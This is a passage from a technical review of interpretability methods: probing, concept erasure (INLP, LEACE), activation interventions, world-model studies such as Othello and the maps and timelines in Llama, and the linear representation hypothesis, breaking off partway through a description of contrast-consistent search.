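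The toy network from the beginning has hidden units h₁ = p + t and h₂ = p − t, where p stands for plural and t for past tense, and its output is (h₁ + h₂)/2. Changing the reading of the tense left the output unchanged. Adding 1 to both units raises both the reading of the plural and the output by 1, so the network uses grammatical number.

In real networks, almost any change to an activation makes the output somewhat worse. Even in the toy network, a change the same size as the last one but in a random direction shifts the output by 0.64 on average. Experimenters therefore also make a control change of the same size that is unrelated to the concept. Only the difference between the two effects is evidence that the model uses the concept.

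### Following a probe's gradient

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how an LSTM language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. This is hard when another noun comes between them, as in "the estimate of the economists suggests". They measured how often the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether the verb should be singular or plural, and then intervened on those activations.

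1. Run the model up to the subject and stop.
2. Let the probe predict the number, and compute its error from the right answer.
3. Change the activation slightly in the direction that reduces this error.
4. Let the model read the rest of the sentence.

The third step uses a gradient, as back-propagation does, but it changes the activation and leaves all the weights alone. For a linear probe that gives the plural a probability of σ(w·h), the new activation is

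h′ = h + η (z − σ(w·h)) w,

where z is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and η is the step size, here 0.5. Suppose w is (2, 1) and h is (−0.5, 1), so the probe gives the plural a probability of 0.5. If the subject is in fact plural, h′ is (0, 1.25), and the probability rises to 0.78.

In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model had given the incorrect "suggest" a slightly higher score than "suggests". After the intervention, the score for "suggest" fell from −5.70 to −6.44, while the score for "suggests" hardly changed. Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar.

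The first gain is less impressive than it looks, because the test contained only 41 ordinary sentences and the model went from 32 right answers to 35. On the 369 nonsense sentences, it gained 18. Giulianelli and colleagues did not report a control change of the same size, but a random disturbance would be more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it, and the scores of the other words in the sentence barely changed. The effect also lasted to later words, where probes read grammatical number more accurately than before, even from parts of the network that the intervention had not touched. This is decent evidence that the model used what the probes had found, although the method could not improve a model in practice, since it needs the right answer. Researchers later used probe gradients in the same way on models trained on board games.

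### Erasure by projection

The gradient method moves a concept towards a chosen value. Erasure tries to remove the concept altogether. If w holds the weights of a linear probe, the projection

x′ = x − (w·x / |w|²) w

removes everything the probe can see, because w·x′ is 0 for every x.

We can try this on the four jobs from the discussion of debiased word vectors: "nurse" (0.6, 0.8), "nanny" (0.8, 0.6), "mechanic" (−0.6, −0.8) and "engineer" (−0.8, −0.6). A probe trained to separate "nurse" and "nanny" from "mechanic" and "engineer" might learn w = (1, 1). Projecting out w turns "nurse" and "engineer" into (−0.1, 0.1), and "nanny" and "mechanic" into (0.1, −0.1). No classifier can recover the groups, because each remaining vector is shared by one word from each group.

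But the probe might instead learn (0.8, 0.6), which separates the four words just as well. Projecting that direction away turns "nurse" into (−0.17, 0.22), "mechanic" into (0.17, −0.22), and the other two words into (0, 0). A new probe can still separate "nurse" from "mechanic". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeated the step. They trained a probe, projected its direction away, trained another on the result, and continued until no linear probe did better than always choosing the most common label. They called this iterative nullspace projection (INLP). In our example, a second round would reduce all four words to (0, 0), which would remove the remaining difference but also destroy whatever else the vectors contained.

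After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning words apart from female-leaning ones had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A network with one hidden layer still got 85.0 per cent right. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, since they had tried to block only linear classifiers.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs for predicting words. They removed a property from the last layer's activations and passed the result to the part of BERT that chooses the word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and its accuracy before any removal was 94 per cent. The results, in per cent apart from the number of directions, were:

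| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction without random directions | Word prediction without the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
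| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The clearest results are for parts of speech. Removing the directions that encode the 12 classes lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only four. A probe can identify phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not lower accuracy. Grammatical relations are a poor test because INLP had to remove nearly the whole space, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage.

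Elazar and colleagues checked whether the projection had removed too much else by giving the property's labels back as extra inputs and retraining the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations.

BERT's input in this experiment included the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to copy. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.0 per cent. It fell to 33.3 per cent when they removed information about the 12 parts of speech, compared with 54.6 per cent for the random control. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, but on nouns it fell only from 43 to 34. In some sentences BERT now predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "final" instead of "a".

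They also compared each property's probe accuracy with its importance for word prediction, and found a rank correlation of only 0.085. This result is fragile, though it became a common argument against probing. With six properties, only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been statistically significant. The comparison also uses raw accuracy, which is high for types of name mainly because most words are not names. If we subtract the share of the most common label from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation calculated from the table rises to 0.77. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a single property that is easy to read but unnecessary for word prediction is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not imply importance.

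Even there, the conclusion applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed information about phrase boundaries from earlier layers, predictions suffered most from removal at layers 5 to 7. BERT may use that information in those layers but no longer use it by the last layer.

### What LEACE guarantees

INLP removes far more directions than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the direction between two classes' mean vectors. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well and changed words' nearest neighbours less.

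*LEACE* (2023) proved that some linear probe can do better than a constant guess, which ignores the activation, if and only if the classes' mean activations differ. A linear probe's average output for a class equals its output for the class's mean. If the means are all equal, the probe's average output is therefore the same for every class. With the usual training losses, variation around that average can't reduce the loss, so the probe can't beat a constant guess.

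The method computes the smallest change that makes the means equal, with no probe to train. For two classes, let d be the difference between their means, μ the overall mean, and Σ the covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers in the activation vary together. The formula then reduces to

x′ = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d.

The fraction estimates how far x lies towards one of the classes, and the formula moves x back along d by that amount. Of all linear transformations (with an added constant) that make the class means equal, this one produces the smallest mean squared change in the activations. In the example with four jobs, the means are (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, −0.7), so LEACE removes the diagonal direction in one step. It removes at most one direction for two classes and at most 17 for 18 parts of speech. On the same 18 classes, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 directions from BERT's activations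 without finishing.

The guarantee has limits that matter for interventions:

- It covers only linear probes. In the four-word example of a control task, both classes of random labels have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, although a probe with two hidden units can read those labels perfectly. The model's later layers contain hidden units too.
- It holds for a whole collection of data and may fail within a part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender could be unreadable across all professions and still be readable among nurses.
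- Equal means do not make every linear score useless. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, a score can still rank one group above the other more often than not. If one group scores −1, −1 and 2 and the other scores 0 each time, both average 0, but the second group wins two-thirds of the comparisons.

When *LEACE* repeated the amnesic experiment on BERT, erasing part-of-speech information had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Erasing it with INLP had the largest effect at layer 6, so the layer where a model appears to use a concept can depend on the erasure method. Neither result matches the probing results of Tenney and colleagues, who found that part of speech became readable in the early layers.

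Because LEACE makes such small changes, one can apply it at every layer. This closes a gap in earlier experiments, where later layers could often recover a property removed from one layer. The paper did this for parts of speech in LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models from 2023. The measure is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better:

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
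|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech erased with SAL, an older method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The paper calls this strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. That is plausible for LLaMA, but Pythia did worse than a model that ignores context and uses only word frequencies. Losing parts of speech can't explain this by itself, so the erasure must have disrupted Pythia in other ways. The random control is also weak here, because a handful of random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions will usually miss the few directions along which activations vary most.

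### Replacing a concept

Erasing a concept can show that it matters, but not whether the model uses it as a linguist would expect. Replacing the concept's value with a different one lets researchers make a more specific prediction about the output.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, chose sentences with two possible structures. "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" can continue with "were", if she saw both, or with "was", if "the dog was falling" is a separate clause. They changed BERT's activations for a sentence by gradient descent until a structural probe like Hewitt and Manning's produced one of the two parse trees. They then ran BERT's remaining layers on the changed activations, which they called counterfactual embeddings. If BERT uses the structure, the tree in which she saw both should make "were" more likely, and the other tree should make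 "was" more likely.

Probes that predict the distances between words in the tree produced this effect across 243 such sentences. At layers 4 to 21 of the model, with the best of these probes (which had three layers), the plural tree raised the probability of plural verbs more than the singular tree did. A second type of sentence gave similar results. This design has a good built-in control because the two changes use the same probe and procedure and differ only in the tree. Probes that predict each word's depth in the tree were also accurate but had no consistent effect.

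The outcome was different for a version of BERT retrained to answer questions. For "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?", the answer should depend on the syntax tree. The probes recovered trees about as well as before, and they recovered the intended trees from the changed activations, but the model's answers depended more on which layer the researchers had changed than on which tree they had put in. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use the syntax the probes detect, but admit that the result can't prove it.

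Another way to replace a concept is to swap activations between two inputs. The experimenter runs the model on "The dog near the trees" and on "The dogs near the trees", copies the activation at "dogs" into the first run, and checks whether the model now predicts "are" instead of "is". Researchers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching. Copying the whole activation also copies everything else that differs between the two inputs, so a more precise version copies only the part that lies along a concept direction. If w has length 1 and h_A and h_B are the two activations, the new one is

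h_A − (w·h_A) w + (w·h_B) w.

In the toy network, a plural subject in the past tense gives the hidden activation (2, 0), and a singular subject in the present gives (0, 0). Replacing the plural part of the first activation with that of the second gives (1, −1), the activation for a singular subject in the past, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Replacing the tense part instead gives (1, 1), the activation for a plural subject in the present, and the output stays at 1. Both edits therefore leave the network in a state it could have reached without intervention.

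### Damage to correlated concepts

Concepts in real text are correlated, so erasing one can damage another. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under conditions that favour the probe. Suppose the first number of an activation encodes a person's profession and the second their gender, and the model's classifier uses only the profession. Suppose the hardest cases in the probe's training data are (1, 1) for women and (−1, −1) for men. The second number alone separates them perfectly, but common training methods tend towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes. The gap is 2 along the gender axis and 2.83 along the diagonal, so the probe learns the diagonal, which also encodes profession.

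Projecting away the diagonal moves a person from (0.5, 2) to (−0.75, 0.75). The first number changes sign, so the classifier now gets the profession wrong, even though it never used gender. In an amnesic experiment, this error would count as evidence that the classifier used gender.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem with classifiers that could not have learned to rely on the concept, because it had never varied in their training data. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". After enough rounds of INLP, this classifier was guessing at every level of correlation they tried between negation and contradiction, but not when the two were uncorrelated. Removing random directions does not reveal this error, because random directions rarely line up with the correlated feature.

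LEACE causes less damage but does not solve the problem. It has to change every number whose mean differs between the groups to make the means equal, and in this example that includes the profession. A better remedy is to fit the eraser on balanced data, with as many women as men in each profession, so that only the gender number differs on average. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a newer method called SPLINCE blocks linear probes for the concept while preserving how the activations vary with the task's labels. As a sanity check for any method, Kumar and colleagues propose applying it to a model known not to use the concept and confirming that the model does not start to rely on the concept.

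### Traces that survive erasure

An intervention can also remove too little, and the model may still use non-linear traces of the concept. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by using the gradients of a non-linear probe to remove what that probe can detect. However, blocking one non-linear probe does not block them all, and *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block them all in general without destroying other information.

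*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* describes a trade-off in which a more powerful intervention removes more of the concept but may also cause more collateral damage, making it harder to tell why the output changed. Linear erasure results are therefore inconclusive by themselves, since a large change in output may come from damage to something else and a lack of change may come from incomplete removal.

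### States the model never enters

A model's later layers learned to process the activations that earlier layers produce, and their response to any others may be meaningless. Suppose we add a third unit to the toy network that computes h₂ − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and adds the result to the output. For all four possible inputs h₂ is at most 1, so the new unit always adds 0. A plural subject in the present tense has activation (1, 1), and lowering the tense reading by 1 changes it to (0, 2). The output jumps from 1 to 2, so the network appears to use tense, but no real input produces this activation. Something similar may have happened with Pythia.

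Tucker and colleagues considered a version of this worry, because their method resembles adversarial attacks, in which tiny, carefully chosen changes make a network misclassify a picture. They replied that they only moved BERT between two valid readings of a sentence, and that the effects went in the direction grammar predicts, which an arbitrary disruption would be unlikely to produce. Swapping whole activations between real inputs avoids much of the problem, but swapping a single component can still create a combination that never occurs with real inputs.

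### Scoring the interventions

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring these faults before drawing conclusions from a model's output. Completeness (C) measures how fully an intervention sets the target concept to its intended value, and selectivity (S) measures how little it changes other concepts, which is different from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Both range from 0 to 1 and rely on probes to read the concepts. Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is also 0.

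Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in a probe's probabilities for another concept to the largest possible change. Suppose an intervention on grammatical number lowers a tense probe's probability for the past from 0.9 to 0.7. The largest possible change is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or 0.78. If completeness is 1, reliability is 0.88.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used these scores to compare its new method with three older ones on Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. The new method had perfect completeness and the highest reliability on all but one set of sentences. Such scores are useful for ruling out bad interventions, but a high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring probes may rely on correlated features, as in Kumar and colleagues' example, and selectivity covers only the concepts that researchers chose to measure.

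### When any algorithm fits

Interchange interventions can also test whether a model follows a particular algorithm. The researcher looks for a transformation of the activations in which a few coordinates behave like one of the algorithm's variables. If the model follows the algorithm, swapping those coordinates between two inputs should change the model's output exactly as swapping the variable would change the algorithm's output.

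Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions any network can match any algorithm in this test if the transformation can be any invertible non-linear map. Roughly, this is because activations usually identify the sentence, as Pimentel and colleagues argued. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore work out the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable itself and, after a swap, return an activation that leads to the required output. A match can then result from the map's computation rather than the model's. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues achieved a perfect match on language models with random weights, even though these models could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

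This is the earlier dispute about powerful probes in a new form, and intervening on the model does not settle it. Allowing only simple maps, such as rotations, makes a good match much harder to get by accident, but it assumes that models store their variables in a simple, roughly linear form, which the test cannot itself establish. Tucker and colleagues also found that interventions using three-layer probes changed BERT's output more consistently than those using linear ones, which is evidence against always choosing the simplest probe.

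### When an activation represents something

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three criteria for saying that an activation represents a property of the input. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activation to misrepresent the property. The third criterion separates representation from correlation. A map can show a river in the wrong place. If an activation could never be wrong in a similar way about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, there is little reason to say that it represents the subject's grammatical number.

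The agreement experiment of Giulianelli and colleagues meets the first of the three conditions, since probes on the second layer predicted the verb's grammatical number with about 90 per cent accuracy in sentences where the model chose the right verb. It meets the second fairly well, because moving the activation towards the correct number made the model choose the right verb more often, though a control change would have made the evidence stronger.

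The sentences in which the model chose the wrong verb are evidence for misrepresentation. In these sentences, probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any other noun had appeared, and their accuracy fell below chance after a noun of the opposite number. A probe without information would be right about half the time, so accuracy below chance suggests that the activation often carried the wrong number, which the model then used for the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues instead concluded that the information was gone. Erasure could not have provided this kind of evidence, because an activation with no trace of number cannot carry the wrong number.

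## Probes for world states and truth in large language models, 2021–2026

Most of the probes described so far predicted a property of a sentence, such as its tense or parse tree. From 2021, researchers increasingly probed for what a text is about, such as the state of a game, the location of a city, or whether a statement is true. Grammar alone does not determine these labels, but a probe can often predict them from vocabulary, and much of the argument about these probes concerns how to rule that out.

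An early example is *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) by Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas. Their texts described a situation and a series of changes to it, such as pouring liquid from one beaker into another. Linear probes on the model's activations predicted the resulting state better than chance, though far from perfectly, and editing the activations predictably changed the text the model wrote next. But a description of beakers tends to mention the things a probe has to predict, a problem that a board game recorded as a bare list of moves avoids.

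### A board learned from moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, and a disc can change colour several times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They did not give it the rules or the layout of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. They also trained a copy without any of the games that begin with one particular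 opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent, so memorised games can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47 per cent of the time. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
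|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The probe's hidden layer hardly helped on the untrained network, so the probe was probably not reconstructing the board on its own from a record of the moves.

To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues edited its activations along the probe's gradient, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done, until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer to stop those layers from recovering the old board. If the network uses the board, its N most likely moves should then be the N legal moves on the edited board. A prediction of A, B and D when A, B and C are legal counts as two errors, one for the wrong move and one for the missing one. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number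 of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Over another 1,000, with edited boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The experiment compared edited activations with unedited ones, not with activations changed at random by the same amount. The lack of a random control matters less here than in most intervention experiments, because random damage would be unlikely to produce the right moves for a different board. The impossible boards also address the worry that the later layers may be unable to handle an edited activation, since the network applied the rules correctly to boards it could never have met in training.

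### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear form. But in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. They trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy reached 99.6 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for linear probes that predicted black or white.

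Suppose m is +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and b is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × b is +1. If the network stores m along a direction, a positive value means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's turns, so a linear probe can't use that direction to read colour over a whole game. A probe with a hidden layer can combine m with b, as in the earlier example of two inputs that differ or agree. Since the rules are the same for both players, storing the colours themselves would do little to improve the network's predictions.

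The new labels also simplified the intervention. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation at each layer, without gradient descent. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, about as low as with the older method, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also finds that the board state is represented linearly, and that a linear probe can recover it even from a single-layer network. In the eight-layer network, probe accuracy rose from 90.8 per cent at the first layer to 99.5 per cent by the last layers. The first-layer accuracy probably comes largely from simple facts, such as which squares have a disc and who first played there. The later rise is better evidence that the network works out which discs have been flipped.

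The network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. From about the thirtieth move, its predicted moves were often correct at an earlier layer than its board representation was. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may suffice late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the board representation in these positions reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network may use both the board and simpler rules. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models of different designs on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and found that their board features were very similar, so the board representation is unlikely to be a quirk of one small network.

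### Places and dates

With models trained on ordinary text, researchers can compare activations with the coordinates of places and the dates of events instead of a game board. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of about 40,000 places through Meta's Llama 2 models and saved the activation at the end of each name. They trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activation. Other probes predicted when a historical figure died, when a song, film or book came out, and when a newspaper published a headline.

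They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the results on names that the probe had not seen were:

| Names | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
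| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

A probe could predict the locations of places well even if the model had no map. Suppose the model has one direction for being in France and another for being in Japan. A latitude probe can give the French direction a weight of 46 and the Japanese one a weight of 36, which puts every town at the middle latitude of its country. The geography would then come from the probe's training data. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection and tested it by leaving one country at a time out of that data. For each place, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.071 when the probe had seen other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had not. The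 probes tended to put a left-out country on the correct side of the map but not in the correct spot. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark call these results weak evidence for a map or timeline inside the model, because groupings that don't follow borders or decades could also produce them.

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) recovered a rough map of the 50 largest American cities from newspaper texts without a language model. They used latent semantic analysis to measure how similar the cities' contexts were, then applied multidimensional scaling, which arranges points so that similar items end up close together. The resulting positions correlated with the cities' real longitude and latitude, and simple co-occurrence counts gave the same result. However, *Spatial representations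 without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the text did not determine absolute positions, so a map with north and south reversed would have fit it equally well.

Llama's map covers far more places in much more detail, but the difference is partly due to the method. Louwerse and Zwaan gave their procedure no coordinates, while a probe learns the orientation and scale of the map from thousands of labelled places. Gupta and colleagues had already used such a probe to predict numerical facts about countries from word2vec vectors. High R² values therefore don't show that Llama does more than summarise which names occur in similar contexts.

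*World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes this comparison systematic by repeating published probing analyses with static word vectors in place of the models' activations. The static vectors also pass controls, such as comparison with keywords, that earlier studies used to rule out explanations based on vocabulary. Where language models did better, the paper distinguishes sorting names into countries or centuries from ordering them within each one. Richer word associations should improve the sorting, but a map or timeline should also produce the correct order within each country or century.

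### What counts as a world model

Gurnee and Tegmark described their findings as "basic ingredients of a world model", a term that people use in many ways. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed a definition that researchers can test. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, turns its activations into a simplified description of the situation that produced the input. To exclude trivial cases, they add three conditions:

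- **Learned:** no equally simple function gets the description directly from the input.
- **Emergent:** no simple function gets it from the output, so the task did not simply ask for it.
- **Causal:** the description predicts some aspect of the output, including when someone edits it.

Othello fits this definition of a world model well. Because discs change colour, the board is not a linear function of the list of moves. The network has to predict legal moves, not the board, and editing its representation of the board changes the predicted moves in line with the rules. The definition requires only that the network represent the current state, not that it can simulate the effects of actions, which many people expect of a world model.

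For place and time, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave the first condition open, because co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear map. This seems too strict on a literal reading of the definition. Llama's input is a name, not a row of co-occurrence counts, and no linear function of an unfamiliar name could give the place's location. The model must have learned the location in training, though perhaps only as a summary of co-occurrence, as word2vec did. The causal condition is harder to meet. Gurnee and Tegmark ran basic interventions on single neurons that respond to place or date, but the maps came from probes. One could test whether a model uses its map by moving a city's representation along the probe's directions and asking the model which cities are nearby.

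### The linear representation hypothesis

The Othello and map results both support the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent many concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) noted that people used this name for several claims, and stated each one precisely in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

The last step of a language model takes the dot product of the final activation h with an output vector u for each word, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. It follows that

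log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king).

Park, Choe and Veitch treat a concept such as "male to female" as a set of word pairs that differ only in that respect. In one form of the linear representation hypothesis, the differences u_queen − u_king, u_woman − u_man and so on are all positive multiples of the same direction f. If so, h·f determines the odds of the female word for every pair, apart from a constant that depends on the pair, and a linear probe can therefore detect the concept.

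Another form concerns changing the concept. If two contexts differ only in how likely they make the female word, their activations should differ by a positive multiple of some direction d. Adding d to an activation should then make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting unrelated choices, such as whether the next word is English or French.

The direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction for changing that concept alone. Suppose the direction for reading "female" is f = (0, 1) and the direction for reading "royal" is r = (1, 1). Adding f to the activation raises the log odds of the female word by 1, since f·f = 1, but it also raises the log odds of the royal word by 1, since f·r = 1. Adding d = (−1, 1) instead raises the log odds of the female word by 1, since d·f = 1, and leaves those of the royal word unchanged, since d·r = 0. Editing a model along a good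 probe's direction may therefore change other concepts too.

Park, Choe and Veitch showed that the direction used to detect a concept and the direction used to change it coincide if angles are measured using a formula based on how the output vectors vary across the vocabulary. Under this measure, concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They tested this on Llama 2 with 27 concepts, and for most of them the differences between paired words' output vectors pointed in similar directions. Adding the "male to female" direction to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" more likely than "king". Their definitions apply to the final step, where the model multiplies the activation by the output vectors, so they don't establish how earlier layers compute a concept.

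### Circles and curves

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with neighboring days about 51 degrees apart. A single direction suits a concept that is present or absent, or one that increases steadily, but weekdays repeat, and placing them in order along a line would put Sunday as far as possible from Monday. Engels and colleagues asked the models questions such as what day is two days from Monday, and moved the activation to another day's position on the circle. The answers shifted accordingly, which is evidence that the models use the circle to answer these questions.

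*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces such shapes to how often words occur together. It argues that for words that name times, this frequency depends mostly on how far apart the times are. The four seasons illustrate how this produces a circle. Suppose each season has an association score of 3 with itself, 2 with its neighbours and 1 with the opposite season. Subtracting the average, 2, gives scores of 1, 0 and −1. The vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter have exactly these dot products, and they lie on a circle.

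According to the paper, the same principle arranges historical dates along an open curve and places on a curved sheet. This fits the success of Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes, because a linear probe can recover a position along a curve. For example, the points (t, t²) lie on a curve, and a linear probe can recover t from their first coordinate. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted such a curve to the release dates of songs, films and books in the smallest Llama 2 model, using the earlier study's data. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds that longitude seems to be non-linear in the embeddings it examined.

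Circular and curved representations contradict the hypothesis only if it requires one direction per concept. A linear probe can still recover both coordinates of a day's position on the circle, but no single direction represents "later in the week" for all seven days.

### How training produces directions

Skip-gram and GloVe factor a table of co-occurrence counts, which accounts for much of their linear structure. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, argue that next-word prediction implicitly factors a similar table, with a row for each word and a column for each context, that records whether the word ever follows that context in the training text. In a simplified model, training arranges the word and context vectors according to the singular value decomposition of the centred table, which latent semantic analysis computes explicitly.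 The dimensions with the largest singular values emerge first. For sentences like "The organism that grows roots is", the first dimension separated plants from animals, and the second mammals from other animals.

The analysis simplifies considerably by assuming that training can set the vector for each context freely, whereas a real transformer has to compute that vector from the words.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied when a concept keeps the same direction in different settings. In their example, a network's inputs are red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from that for red squares gives a direction for shape, and the same subtraction for the blue shapes gives a second. The cosine between the two directions is 1 if shape has the same direction for both colours.

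For a simple network without non-linear steps, they calculated the cosine at the end of training as

(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x measures how strongly the inputs vary with particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and ν_y does the same for the desired outputs. If ν_x is 1 and ν_y is 0.04, the cosine is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The cosine reaches 1 only if one of the ratios is zero, so a concept can have somewhat different directions in different settings even after training. The cosine also predicts how well a probe trained only on red shapes will work on blue ones. Yang and colleagues found that non-linear steps reduce the cosine, and that removing these steps improved the transfer of linear probes in Gemma 4, an open language model.

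### Finding truth without labels

A probe for truth could be useful if a model writes something false although its activations contain the correct answer. But training the probe on human labels works only for questions that people can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

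1. Turn each question into two texts that differ only in the answer, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. Save the model's activation for each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". Otherwise a probe could simply detect which word the text ends in.
4. Train a linear probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true.

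Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

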